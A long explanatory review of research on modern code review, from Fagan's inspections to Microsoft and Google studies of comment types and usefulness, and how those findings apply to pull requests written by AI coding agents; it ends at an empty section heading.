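# Code Review Research Before AI, and How Far It Applies to Changes Written by Coding Agents

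## What code review is and what the older studies took for granted

In code review, a software developer reads a colleague's change to a program, usually before it joins the code that the whole team shares. The reviewer looks for faults, asks questions, and then approves the change or sends it back. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird described present-day code review as informal, tool-based and a regular part of the working day. In *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of Google, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues added that it is asynchronous, so the author and reviewer need not work at the same time, and that it covers only the code that changed. Inspection, an older and more formal practice, centres on a meeting.

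Researchers have measured modern code review for about two decades, and for nearly all of that time people wrote the code under review. That has changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found essentially no pull requests from accounts linked to AI coding agents before early 2025 in a sample of GitHub projects whose history went back to 2020. How far the older findings apply to changes written by agents depends on what happens during a review and on what the reviewer could once assume about the author.

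### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer at an online shop fixes how the program rounds prices by editing a private copy of the code. That set of edits is the change. GitHub calls it a pull request, Google a changelist and Meta a diff (programmers everywhere also use "diff" for the display that compares old lines with new ones). *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs named after Google's main review tool, describes what happens next at Google.

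The author uploads a snapshot of the change, which triggers automatic analysers that look for style violations and common mistakes. The author sees the results next to the diff, as a reviewer will, and can clean up the change before anyone else looks. The author then picks reviewers, with suggestions from the tool, and sends the request. More checks then run, often including the project's tests, and a failure stops the request.

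Reviewers read the diff and attach comments to particular lines. For example, a reviewer might ask how the code handles a refund, where the price is negative. Critique keeps the comments as drafts until the reviewer publishes them together, and it marks each one as unresolved unless the reviewer chooses otherwise. The author responds by changing the code or explaining why it should stay as it is, then uploads a new snapshot. This can repeat several times. When the reviewers are satisfied, they mark the change "looks good to me". The author then triggers the merge, the checks run again, and the change becomes part of the shared code. In an emergency, the author can merge first and get the review afterwards.

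Other organisations vary the details. Microsoft's tool CodeFlow, for instance, did not stop an author from merging without approval. But the sequence is general enough that *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers 327 studies, uses nearly the same six steps to describe the whole field.

### Inspection, and why companies gave it up

Formal inspection began at IBM. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes a procedure with five operations for a team of about four: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer who writes the code, and a tester.

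1. Overview: the designer explains the work to the whole team. Fagan thought this unnecessary when the team was inspecting code whose design it had already inspected.
2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, with checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had found.
3. Inspection: the team meets, and a reader paraphrases the material aloud until the group has covered every piece of logic and every branch. The moderator notes each error, its type and its severity. Nobody looks for solutions, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time.
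4. Rework: the designer or programmer fixes everything on the list.
5. Follow-up: the moderator checks the fixes. If more than five percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Some later accounts count six steps because they list planning separately. Fagan limited a meeting to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, and he estimated that the whole cycle took 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software.

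Fagan reported high detection rates, but inspections took a lot of time. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes AT&T's telephone-switch software, where a typical release needed roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants. It estimates that inspections alone lengthened one release's schedule from 60 weeks to 70. Votta had also found that scheduling took up a fifth of an inspection's elapsed time, which Bacchelli and Bird cite to explain why lighter reviews replaced inspections.

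The delay might have been worth it if reviewers had found the faults in the meeting, but the evidence on this conflicted. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues compare two AT&T studies in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. In one, of 20 design inspections, only about 5 percent of the faults were first found in the meeting. In the other, of more than 100 code inspections, the figure was 33 percent and varied a great deal from meeting to meeting. McCarthy and colleagues then reviewed the field notes, which were usable for 40 percent of those code inspections, and found that only 30 percent of the faults first found in meetings had come out of a visible discussion. They suspected that many of the rest came from individuals looking at the code a second time, which does not require a meeting.

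The argument for dropping the review meeting was mainly about saving time, and it left open how many faults reviewers would miss without one. Open source developers, who rarely met in person, were already reviewing one another's work by email. Tools such as CodeFlow and Critique later gave companies a record of who had commented on what.

### The practices on which projects converged

By 2013 enough organisations had moved to the lighter form for Rigby and Bird to compare them. They took three Microsoft products (Bing, Office and SQL Server), projects inside the chip maker AMD, and two open source projects led by Google, Android and Chromium OS. Against these they set earlier data from six open source projects, among them Linux and Apache, and from formal inspections at the telecommunications company Lucent. They measured how long reviews took, how large the changes were, how many people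 joined in and how much they discussed, as well as how many files developers came to know through reviewing. Rigby and Bird listed five practices that these very different projects had in common, and Sadowski and colleagues later used the same list to examine Google:

1. Review follows a lightweight, flexible process.
2. Reviews happen early (before the change is merged), quickly and often. The median review in the company and Google-led projects took between 15 and 21 hours. At Lucent the median inspection had taken ten days.
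3. Changes are small. The median was 44 changed lines at AMD and in Android and 78 in Chromium OS, against 263 at Lucent.
4. Two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. The new data showed only that two was the usual number of active reviewers; the claim that it was the best number came from older work on inspection.
5. Review has turned from finding defects into solving problems as a group. AMD's tool had a field for recording defects, and in 87 percent of reviews it was empty.

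Rigby and Bird conjectured that practices which many projects arrive at separately are probably good ones. The inference is reasonable but not strong. The projects were not entirely separate, since Android and Chromium OS both used Gerrit, in which Google engineers had reimplemented their company's internal practice. Projects can also converge on a practice because it takes little effort, just as easily as because it catches faults. In addition, for Android and Chromium OS the researchers kept only reviews with at least one comment from a human reviewer, so the data excluded silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing.

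### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on such questions, and they have different weaknesses. Some researchers classify review comments by subject, as Bacchelli and Bird did with 570 comments at Microsoft. This shows what reviewers wrote about but not what they missed or chose not to mention. Others run seeded-defect experiments, in which they put known faults into a program and count how many the reviewers find. This gives a true detection rate, but usually for a small program with artificial faults, and often with students as reviewers. In one experiment that Porter and colleagues describe, 14 graduate students looked for 45 such faults in a C program of about 4,000 lines. The exact rate can't be computed for ordinary code, because nobody knows how many defects there were to find.

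Researchers can mine project histories to link thousands of past changes and their reviews to later bug reports. This can show that lightly reviewed code has more defects, but not that the light review caused them. Company logs give exact times and counts for a whole workforce. Sadowski and colleagues, for example, had nine million reviewed changes from Google. But logs describe one company and don't explain why people acted as they did. Surveys and interviews supply the reasons, but they rely on memory and on whoever chooses to answer. At Google, 44 of the 98 engineers who received the survey replied.

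In *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, Davila and Nunes (2021) reviewed 139 papers published up to 2019 and found that researchers had mostly evaluated new review tools offline, without human participants, so the number of papers doesn't show how strong the research is.

### How an agent's change reaches a reviewer

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out by reading files, editing them and running commands. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a typical one. A developer gives Copilot a task, and it works in the background, opens a pull request, pushes its edits and asks for a review. The reviewer can comment as usual, and Copilot revises the code when someone with permission to edit the project mentions it by name.

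To the reviewer, this looks much like the process at Google, with a few important differences. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it, as if the requester were an author. The same page says that the project's automated workflows, which usually build and test the code, do not start by default when Copilot pushes a change, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. A person has to look at the change and start them, so the reviewer may be reading code that the project's own checks have not yet run on, whereas at Google the checks come first.

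The reviewer may also not be a person. Since September 2026, a project can let Copilot's separate reviewing tool give an approval that counts towards the required number, though the setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Before then, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reported that AI tools alone had reviewed 58 percent of agent-authored pull requests with a recorded review, and people alone only 8 percent. People may have read some of those changes without leaving a record. For human-authored pull requests in the same projects, the share reviewed by AI tools alone was almost as high, at 53 percent, so the lack of a visible human reader is not limited to agents' code.

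Data sets of this kind identify agents by their accounts. They miss changes that a developer has an agent write on their own machine and then submits under their own name. The review tool may not show that an agent wrote them.

### Four conditions behind the older findings

The older researchers could usually assume that the author of a change understood it, could learn from criticism, worked at a human pace and had a reputation. Their results rest on these four conditions. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which each condition failed. It draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 more.

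The older studies took for granted that the author understands the change. In the reviews Bacchelli and Bird saw at Microsoft, the author wrote a description and answered reviewers' questions in threads beside the code. One developer told Newman and colleagues that an author, asked to explain a choice, replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that." The question would once have exposed a mistake or taught the reviewer something, but it got no explanation. This is not yet the norm, as 24 percent of those surveyed said they met authors who could not explain a change in at least half of cases. But of the respondents who could compare, 49 percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26 percent said less often.

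Older studies took for granted that the author learns from comments. Fagan counted this among the main benefits of inspection, since programmers discovered within days which errors they were prone to and usually made fewer of them afterwards. An agent does not by default carry a reviewer's remark from one task to the next. A developer in the 2026 interviews said that after they blocked a pull request, "a month later I get another very similar PR." Reviewers also write comments that a colleague would need to hear only once. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi and colleagues, 2026) found that most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its particular context. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, however, more respondents said that the same kinds of mistakes had become rarer across pull requests (32 percent) than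 said they had become more common (24 percent). Newman and colleagues suggest that the two samples may differ. Mistakes could also become rarer because the models improve, without any author learning from comments.

The older studies took for granted that people wrote the code, at a pace reviewers could match. When Sadowski and colleagues studied Google, its 25,000 or so developers made about 20,000 changes each workday, less than one each, so the company could expect its staff to review them all. One developer interviewed in 2026 said they could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone, "because there's so many coming in so fast and they're so big", and had built an AI agent to help. Rigby and Bird found quick reviews of small changes at a time when writing code took longer than reading it.

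The older studies assumed that reviewers could judge an author's record. Google designed Critique around trust in colleagues, and did not require reviewers to check that an author had dealt with minor comments. Reviewers elsewhere also read more lightly when they know that someone's code usually works. A developer in the 2026 study had given up that habit and now gave every pull request "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because an author's reputation no longer showed how much of the change they had read. Even before agents, this was the least reliable of the four conditions. Open source projects have always taken changes from strangers, and in Rigby and Bird's data 54 percent of Android's developers had modified fewer than five files. Research on reviewing newcomers' code may therefore be a better guide to reviewing agents' changes than research on reviewing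 a trusted teammate's code.

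## Classified review comments: what reviewers raise, and how rarely it is a bug

When Bacchelli and Bird asked programmers at Microsoft why they review code, the most common top reason was finding defects. The two researchers also read a sample of review discussions, and only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Studies of another company, a university course and two open source projects likewise found that most of what review turns up has no effect on how the program behaves. These numbers can't support the conclusion, which some have drawn, that code review does not find bugs.

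### What reviewers wrote about at Microsoft

Bacchelli and Bird first watched 17 people from 16 product teams each review a change, asked them to explain their work as they would to a newcomer, and then interviewed them. Next they drew 200 discussion threads at random from CodeFlow, printed each of the 570 comments on a card, and sorted the cards into groups without deciding the groups in advance. Finally, they sent one survey to 600 managers and another to 2,000 programmers and testers who regularly approved reviews; 165 managers and 873 programmers answered.

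The programmers ranked their three main reasons for reviewing. Finding defects came first for 44 percent and code improvement for 39 percent. Bacchelli and Bird used "code improvement" to mean better readability, consistency or tidiness with no effect on correctness. Far fewer gave first place to finding a better solution (17 percent), keeping the team aware of changes (9 percent) or passing on knowledge (8 percent). These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some programmers must have put more than one reason first. Managers answered similarly, with 44 percent putting defects first and 31 percent code improvement.

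The order was different in the comments, where code improvement was the largest group, with 165 comments (29 percent) divided almost evenly between better coding practices, unneeded code and readability. Questions and answers about what a change did and why were the second largest group. Defects were fourth of nine groups, with 78 comments (14 percent). Of those, 65 concerned logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and most were simple errors in corner cases the change's author had not considered. Only six comments raised a high-level problem and five a security problem, although managers had said they wanted review to catch design errors as well.

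Bacchelli and Bird's 14 percent comes only from threads with at least two comments, so it leaves out any bug that a reviewer pointed out in a single comment and the code's author fixed without replying. The 570 comments also include code authors' replies, so 14 percent is not the share of reviewers' own remarks that were about bugs. Neither limitation is likely to hide many deep design criticisms, since those tend to start a discussion.

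### Why bugs take more understanding

Bacchelli and Bird considered whether the gap arose because the sample was too small, the changes contained few real defects, or programmers counted improvements as defects. They rejected all of these explanations because of what they heard in interviews. Some interviewees complained that reviewers looked for easy errors, and others admitted that they checked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code. A senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

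Their explanation is that finding a defect requires a deeper understanding of the change than anything else a reviewer does, and that reviewers often don't have it. When the developer at the online shop changed how the program rounds prices, for example, a reviewer could spot a confusing variable name by reading one line. To notice that refunds now round the wrong way, the reviewer would have to know that refunds are negative prices and pass through the same code, and the diff may show neither fact.

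Bacchelli and Bird's survey supports this account. Programmers said that finding defects required the most understanding of any purpose of review, followed by suggesting alternative solutions, and that both required much more than code improvement. Of the respondents, 91 percent said they took longer to review files they did not know, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Understanding was also the clearest difficulty in the interviews. To understand a change, reviewers read the description, ran the code or sent emails, and in 20 to 40 percent of cases they talked to the author in person.

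This is good evidence about what reviewing feels like, but weaker evidence about why so few comments were about defects. Nobody measured whether the reviewers who understood a change best found more of its bugs. The interviews also can't rule out that the changes contained few bugs, since authors usually test their code before sending it out. Later studies show how much this could matter.

### Sorting the problems into two kinds

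Other researchers have divided the problems found in review into two kinds. A functional defect makes the program behave wrongly. A maintainability issue is a fault in the code's readability or structure that a user would never notice. Researchers often call it an evolvability defect because it makes the program harder to change later.

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) compared reviews by professionals with reviews by students. The professionals worked on three products, each with more than a million lines of code, at a company that made engineering design software. Mäntylä sat in on nine of their reviews, recorded them, and listed 388 findings. These reviews were closer to inspections than to reviews in CodeFlow, since one to four colleagues read the code beforehand and then met the author, usually for 30 to 90 minutes. The 87 students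 worked in 23 groups, reviewing small Java programs as part of a course, and recorded 371 findings.

Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality as a defect, and they classed doubtful cases as functional. Even so, maintainability issues made up more than 70 percent of the findings in both the company and student reviews. Excluding false positives (findings that turned out not to be problems), the share was 77 percent for the company and 85 percent for the students. The company's reviewers mostly commented on structure, for example that a function belonged in another part of the program or that a simpler method existed. Layout, which a formatting tool can mostly fix, accounted for about a tenth of the maintainability issues. Lassenius independently classified 95 of the findings and agreed with Mäntylä on 82 percent of them, so the categories are usable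 but imprecise.

Siy and Votta had already found a similar pattern in 130 inspection sessions, classing 60 percent of the findings as maintainability issues, 18 percent as functional defects and 22 percent as false positives. Excluding the false positives, 77 percent were maintainability issues, the same share as at the company in the Finnish study. Older inspection research mostly left out maintainability findings, which helped create the impression that inspections were about bugs.

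*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) studied the edits authors made to their code between sending it for review and having it accepted, rather than the findings reviewers raised. The researchers wanted projects that reviewed every change, but of the more than 30 they examined that claimed to have some kind of review, only two had a record of doing so. These were ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation program written mostly in C. The researchers compared successive versions of the code by hand and classified more than 1,400 edits.

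| Study | What the researchers classified | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 388 findings in 9 reviews | 23% | 77% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 371 findings in 23 reviews | 15% | 85% |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, random tasks | 892 edits | 19% | 81% |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, latest tasks | 361 edits | about 25% | about 75% |
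| Beller and colleagues, GROMACS | 216 edits | 31% | 69% |

The percentages for Mäntylä and Lassenius exclude false positives. The results agree closely enough across two languages, several kinds of team and two counting methods that people often quote a ratio of three to one. Changes to code comments were the most common type of edit in both open source projects, at about a fifth of the total.

Beller and colleagues also found that review comments don't fully match the changes made to the code. Authors and reviewers dropped 7 to 9 percent of the suggestions in ConQAT and 35 percent in GROMACS, and 10 to 22 percent of the edits were not made in response to a written comment. ConQAT's developers said that these edits were almost always improvements the author had decided on alone, but they occurred only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something. A reviewer's comment may therefore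 prompt an author to make other improvements, though the researchers did not test this.

The three-to-one ratio depends on what testing has already caught. In both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings, developers had tested their code before review. They also examined another data set, in which the code had passed only a minimal set of acceptance tests, and there functional defects made up a larger share of what reviewers found. The ratio also counts a renamed variable the same as a fault that loses customers' money, and none of these researchers linked their categories to severity.

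People who accept the ratio still disagree about what it implies. Beller and colleagues think it strengthens the case for review in software that has to last. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that gives this some support. It compared two programs that did the same thing but differed in structure. Adding a feature to the worse one took 28 percent longer, and fixing errors took 36 percent longer. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who built an AI reviewer for the video company Kuaishou, take the opposite view in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*. They cite the Microsoft survey to argue that finding defects is the core purpose of review, and regard the surplus of other comments as a failure to deliver what teams most need. Counting comments can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what review is for.

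### A share of comments is not a detection rate

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft reported that only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect, while at least 50 percent concerned long-term maintainability. They did not say how many comments they had examined or how they had classified them in this short paper, which accompanied a conference talk. Their claim in the text is also narrower than the title. They wrote that reviews "often do not find functionality issues that should block a code submission". Their main complaint was that companies spend a great deal of time on review without asking which changes benefit from it.

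The 15 percent is close to the 14 percent that Bacchelli and Bird had found, so the figure is believable. The problem is the conclusion drawn from it in the title. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post in reply, objects that the share of comments about defects gives no information about the share of defects that reviewers find (the detection rate).

Suppose two teams at the online shop, checkout and warehouse, each review 100 changes, and each team's changes contain 40 functional defects. Checkout's reviewers write 200 comments, 30 of which each point out a different defect. That is 15 percent of their comments and a detection rate of 75 percent. Warehouse's reviewers write 40 comments, 20 of which each point out a different defect. That is half of their comments but a detection rate of 50 percent. Ranking the teams by the share of comments that concern defects would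 put warehouse first, even though checkout found more of its defects.

If every comment about a defect identifies a different real one, the relation is

detection rate = (comments per change × share of comments about defects) ÷ defects per change.

For checkout this gives 2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. The share is only one of three quantities on the right-hand side, and it can change while the detection rate stays the same. If checkout installs a formatting tool that makes 100 of its reviewers' remarks about spacing unnecessary, the share doubles to 30 percent, but they find as many bugs as before. If checkout's authors test more carefully, so that only 8 defects reach the reviewers and they find 6, the detection rate is still 75 percent. But those 6 comments are now among 170 others, so the share falls to about 3 percent.

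The blog post's rougher example assumes an average of four comments per review, so that a 15 percent share would mean more than half of reviews contained a comment about a defect. That estimate is slightly high. If each comment has an independent 15 percent chance of concerning a defect, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 percent. The figure would be lower if defect comments cluster in a few bad changes, which seems likely, and it could reach 60 percent only if no review had more than one such comment. Even so, finding a possible defect in nearly half of all reviews would support the post's point that code review does find bugs.

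Data from the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied show the same thing. Only about a fifth of the 388 findings were functional defects, but that was still eight or nine per review. The changes were large, between 100 and 5,000 lines, and nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed.

When researchers know which bugs were present, they can measure the trade-off between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms. Lu and colleagues ran their AI reviewer on changes that had caused real failures at the company. With the largest model, Meta's Llama 3.1, one version of the system found 31 percent of the known bugs, and 88 percent of its comments were false alarms. Adding a step to check comments before posting them reduced false alarms to 75 percent, but the system then found only 20 percent of the bugs. The model dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current ones can find, but the trade-off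 is general. A human reviewer who comments only when certain also raises fewer false alarms and misses more bugs.

The objection to Czerwonka and colleagues shows that reviewers could catch a high share of bugs even if only a small share of their comments are about bugs, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Comments on changes written by agents

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) is the nearest equivalent of the older studies for coding agents. The researchers collected pull requests that people had made with four coding agents up to August 2025, and compared core developers, roughly the top fifth by contribution, with the rest. Two of them classified 340 comments by hand, using categories derived from Mäntylä and Lassenius's. Functional defects accounted for 25 percent of core developers' comments and 18 percent of the others', while maintainability accounted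 for 53 and 59 percent. Most of the remaining comments were questions and discussions of design.

If only those two kinds are counted, functional defects make up 32 percent for core developers and 24 percent for the others, which is within or very near the range that Beller and colleagues found for human authors. The old ratio therefore seems to hold, at least roughly. But Cynthia and colleagues took comments only from accepted pull requests, which leaves out changes rejected because they did not work. They also had no human-written changes from the same projects to compare with, and the difference between the two groups of developers was not statistically significant.

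*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) gives a higher figure, placing 38.5 percent of 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests under functional correctness, logic and feature development. That category is broader than functional defects because it includes requests for new features. A language model classified the comments. Neither study has a human baseline, so neither can show whether agents' code draws more complaints about bugs than people's code.

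AI reviewers write many comments about bugs. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. Functional defects were the most common subject within the functional category, with 13,457 comments. Developers rejected 56.5 percent of these, and in 35.8 percent of cases they said that the comment was invalid. A project that adopts such a tool may see a sharp rise in the share of its review comments that are about bugs, but a much smaller rise in the number of real bugs found.

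*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* is the best comparison of agents' and people's changes within the same projects. It covers 9,616 pull requests by agents and 5,574 by people. AI tools wrote 72 percent of the comments on the agents' pull requests and 56 percent of those on the people's. Kacper Duma's team sorted the comments written by people into three groups. They counted a comment as an instruction to an agent if it contained the name of an AI tool and a command such as "fix" or "update". They used similar patterns to identify messages to automated systems, such as a request to rerun the tests, and counted everything else as human review. The rules sorted 96.5 percent of 800 hand-checked comments correctly.

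Instructions to an agent made up 26 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests (1,647 of 6,354) and 1.6 percent of those on people's (72 of 4,412). Review made up 66 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests and 94 percent of those on people's.

Counting only the comments people wrote reverses the comparison between agents' and people's pull requests. Dividing the study's totals by the number of pull requests gives 2.4 comments for each agent's pull request and 1.8 for each person's, so agents' changes appear to get more scrutiny. With only comments written by people, the averages are 0.66 and 0.79, about a sixth lower for agents' changes. Also excluding the instructions and the messages to automated systems gives 0.43 and 0.74, about two fifths lower for agents' changes. The study did not control for the size of the changes, so even the last comparison is rough.

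Some instructions are also review, however. A developer who writes that refunds now round the wrong way and tells Copilot to fix it has found a functional defect, but under the rules the comment counts as an instruction, while "looks good to me" and "thanks" count as human review. The instruction category also includes orders to AI reviewing tools, which have nothing to do with the author. The 26 percent is therefore a more reliable measure of how people address the machine than of how much judging they do.

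Another problem is deciding who counts as a reviewer. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, which also leaves comments addressed to agents out of its main analysis, points out that some agents open pull requests from their own accounts and others from the developer's. When Copilot opens one, the person who assigned the task is not its recorded author, so that person's comments look like a colleague's review. When a developer uses Claude Code, the pull request usually appears under the developer's name, so the same comments would count as the author's and be left out of the analysis. Two teams that work in the same way could have quite different numbers of review comments because they use different agents.

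In older research, a count of comments was a crude but useful measure of how much reviewers took part, because people wrote nearly all the comments and addressed them to another person. For agents' changes, the comments need sorting before a count can be used in a similar way. Comparing versions of the code, as Beller and colleagues did, avoids part of this difficulty. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 58.5 percent of people's needed no revision after submission. That measure doesn't depend on how a developer addressed the agent or whose account opened the pull request, but it doesn't distinguish a change that had no bugs from one whose bugs everyone missed.

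## Authors' ratings of comments, and what reviewer expertise adds

Sorting review comments by subject doesn't show how useful they were, because a comment about a bug can be mistaken and one about a variable name can be worth acting on. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird interviewed developers at Microsoft about the usefulness of comments they had received on their changes, trained a program to imitate the developers' judgements, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments. The program classed about two thirds of all the comments as useful, but only about one third of comments from reviewers who were new to a file.

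### How the Microsoft researchers measured usefulness

The researchers interviewed seven developers from four projects. Each developer rated 20 to 25 comments, drawn at random from recent reviews of their own changes, as useful, somewhat useful or not useful. The developers rated 145 comments in total, almost 69 percent of them as useful or somewhat useful.

Authors gave the top rating to most comments that identified functional defects. More than 60 percent of comments with the middle rating concerned maintainability, including small matters such as indentation. Most comments with the lowest rating were either false positives or remarks that fitted none of the researchers' original categories, such as praise and questions about how the code worked. Questions might help the reviewer, but authors saw no benefit to the code. Authors also gave the lowest rating to comments about future work.

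Since 145 ratings were too few to train a program, the researchers labelled another 844 comments themselves, based on what they had learned from the interviews, and counted "somewhat useful" as useful. As a check, all three labelled the same 100 comments, and they disagreed on three comments. The program then learned a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of simple tests. The most important test was whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment. Of the comments that passed this test, 88 percent were useful. The next most important was the status that participants had given the discussion, since 92 percent of comments marked "won't fix" were not useful.

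As a final check, five developers rated 125 comments they had received and found 97 useful. The program labelled 105 of the 125 useful and was right about 91. By subtraction, it recognised only 14 of the 28 comments the developers had not found useful. In this small sample, it was much better at identifying useful comments than unhelpful ones. On the comments the researchers had labelled themselves, however, it called slightly too few useful.

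The program then classified 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 reviews of five Microsoft products and labeled 65.5 percent of the comments useful. The share varied little, from 63 percent for the email server Exchange to 69 percent for the cloud service Azure.

Two other research groups have adapted the measure. Rahman, Roy and Kula (2018), in *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, studied comments at an unnamed company and counted one as useful if the author changed code within ten lines of it. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, read comments from Nova, a project of the open source community OpenDev (formerly OpenStack). They counted a comment as useful if the author acknowledged the problem, made the change or promised to make it later.

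| Study | Comments | Who or what judged them | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosu and colleagues, interviews | 145 | the authors who received them | almost 69% |
| Bosu and colleagues, five products | about 1.5 million | a program trained on ratings | 65.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 1,116 | a later change within ten lines | 55.5% |
| Turzo and Bosu | 2,500 | two researchers | about 77% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in definition. A promise to fix something later counted in favour of a comment at OpenDev, but the authors interviewed at Microsoft had rejected comments about later work.

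### Reviewers who know the code

At Microsoft, reviewers' comments were much more likely to be useful when the reviewer had experience with the code. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that authors found only 33 percent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. The share rose to about 67 percent on the reviewer's third look and matched the project's long-term average by the fourth. Bosu and colleagues found the same pattern in all five products. Between 32 and 37 percent of comments from first-time reviewers of a file were useful, compared with 65 to 71 percent from people who had reviewed it before, with little further gain after about five reviews. Greiler was an author of both papers and both used Microsoft data, so they don't confirm each other independently.

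Having edited a file mattered less than having reviewed it. In the search engine Bing, reviewers who had changed the file at least once scored 71 percent, against 60 percent for those who never had. In Exchange the difference was only 63 to 62. Reviewers who had changed the file ten times scored no better than those who had changed it once. Newly hired developers improved during their first year and then levelled off. Whether the reviewer belonged to the author's team made almost no difference.

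Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviewers learn very fast. That is plausible, but at least two other things could explain part of the rise in reviewers' scores. Authors may stop inviting reviewers whose comments did not help, so those who return to a file would be better reviewers on average. Newcomers also ask more questions, which the interviewed authors had rated as not useful, so a reviewer's score would rise as they needed to ask fewer.

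The share of useful comments also fell as a change touched more files, though Czerwonka and colleagues noticed the decline only in changes of 20 files or more. Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers skim large changes and then raise false alarms or ask more questions. Even with a lower share, a change of 30 files could receive more useful comments in total than a change of three.

The OpenDev study only partly agrees with these results. Turzo and Bosu surveyed 160 developers, who rated examples of 16 types of comment. Turzo and Bosu then gave each useful comment in the Nova sample the average rating for its type, and each useless one a zero. Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project wrote higher-scoring comments and raised fewer false alarms. The score was not significantly associated with whether the reviewer had reviewed the file before, how much of it they had written,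 or how many files were in the change. Scores were lower when the author and reviewer had reviewed each other's work more often.

Turzo and Bosu considered 15 factors together, whereas the Microsoft researchers examined factors one at a time, which may explain some of the disagreement. Turzo and Bosu's OpenDev model also accounted for very little of the variation between comments, so it is weak evidence that familiarity with a file does not matter. Rahman and colleagues also found that more experienced reviewers wrote more useful comments. All three studies support the claim that experience helps, but their findings differ on which kind of experience does.

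### What the ratings leave out

*Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey, 2016) surveyed 88 core developers of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. They associated review quality mainly with the thoroughness of the feedback, the reviewer's familiarity with the code and the quality of the code itself. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), almost all of them agreed that a reviewer's experience affects the result.

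The counts are in an earlier technical report, *A Qualitative Exploratory Study of How OSS Developers Define Code Review Quality* (Kononenko and Baysal, 2015). Of the 86 people who described a well-done review, 33 mentioned thorough feedback, 26 mentioned understanding the change or the surrounding code, and 17 mentioned timeliness. Only seven mentioned catching bugs, perhaps because the others regarded that as part of being thorough.

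Ratings of individual comments can't measure how thorough a review is. A reviewer who makes one useful comment and misses three bugs has a usefulness score of 100 percent.

An author's rating can also miss a useful comment. Suppose a reviewer at the online shop asks whether refunds pass through the new rounding code. The author wrongly replies that they don't and changes nothing. The comment counts as useless even though it pointed to the bug. A harsh tone may also lead authors to dismiss good comments. At Microsoft, 57 percent of comments with an extremely negative tone were useful, compared with about 79 percent of neutral or mildly negative ones. These figures can't show whether harsh reviewers make worse points or authors resist good points that come with an insult.

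Comments that are easy to act on tend to score better on this measure. In the Microsoft data, 88 percent of discussions with a single comment were useful, but only 51 percent of longer ones were. Words such as "fix", "remove" and "please" were typical of useful comments, while "why" and "how" were typical of the rest. An objection to the design of a change may take ten messages to settle and end with no edit near the original comment, so it will often score worse than a request to rename a variable. Even when the objection counts as useful, it counts no more than the renaming. Turzo and Bosu criticised the division into useful and not useful for this reason, and used a survey to rank types of comment instead, with functional defects at the top and remarks about layout at the bottom.

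Their respondents also disagreed with the seven Microsoft interviewees about questions, which they rated about 4 out of 5, above comments on documentation. Rahman and colleagues found questions about equally often in useful and useless comments. A team that used the Microsoft measure to rank its reviewers might therefore discourage questions that many authors value.

### When the author is an agent

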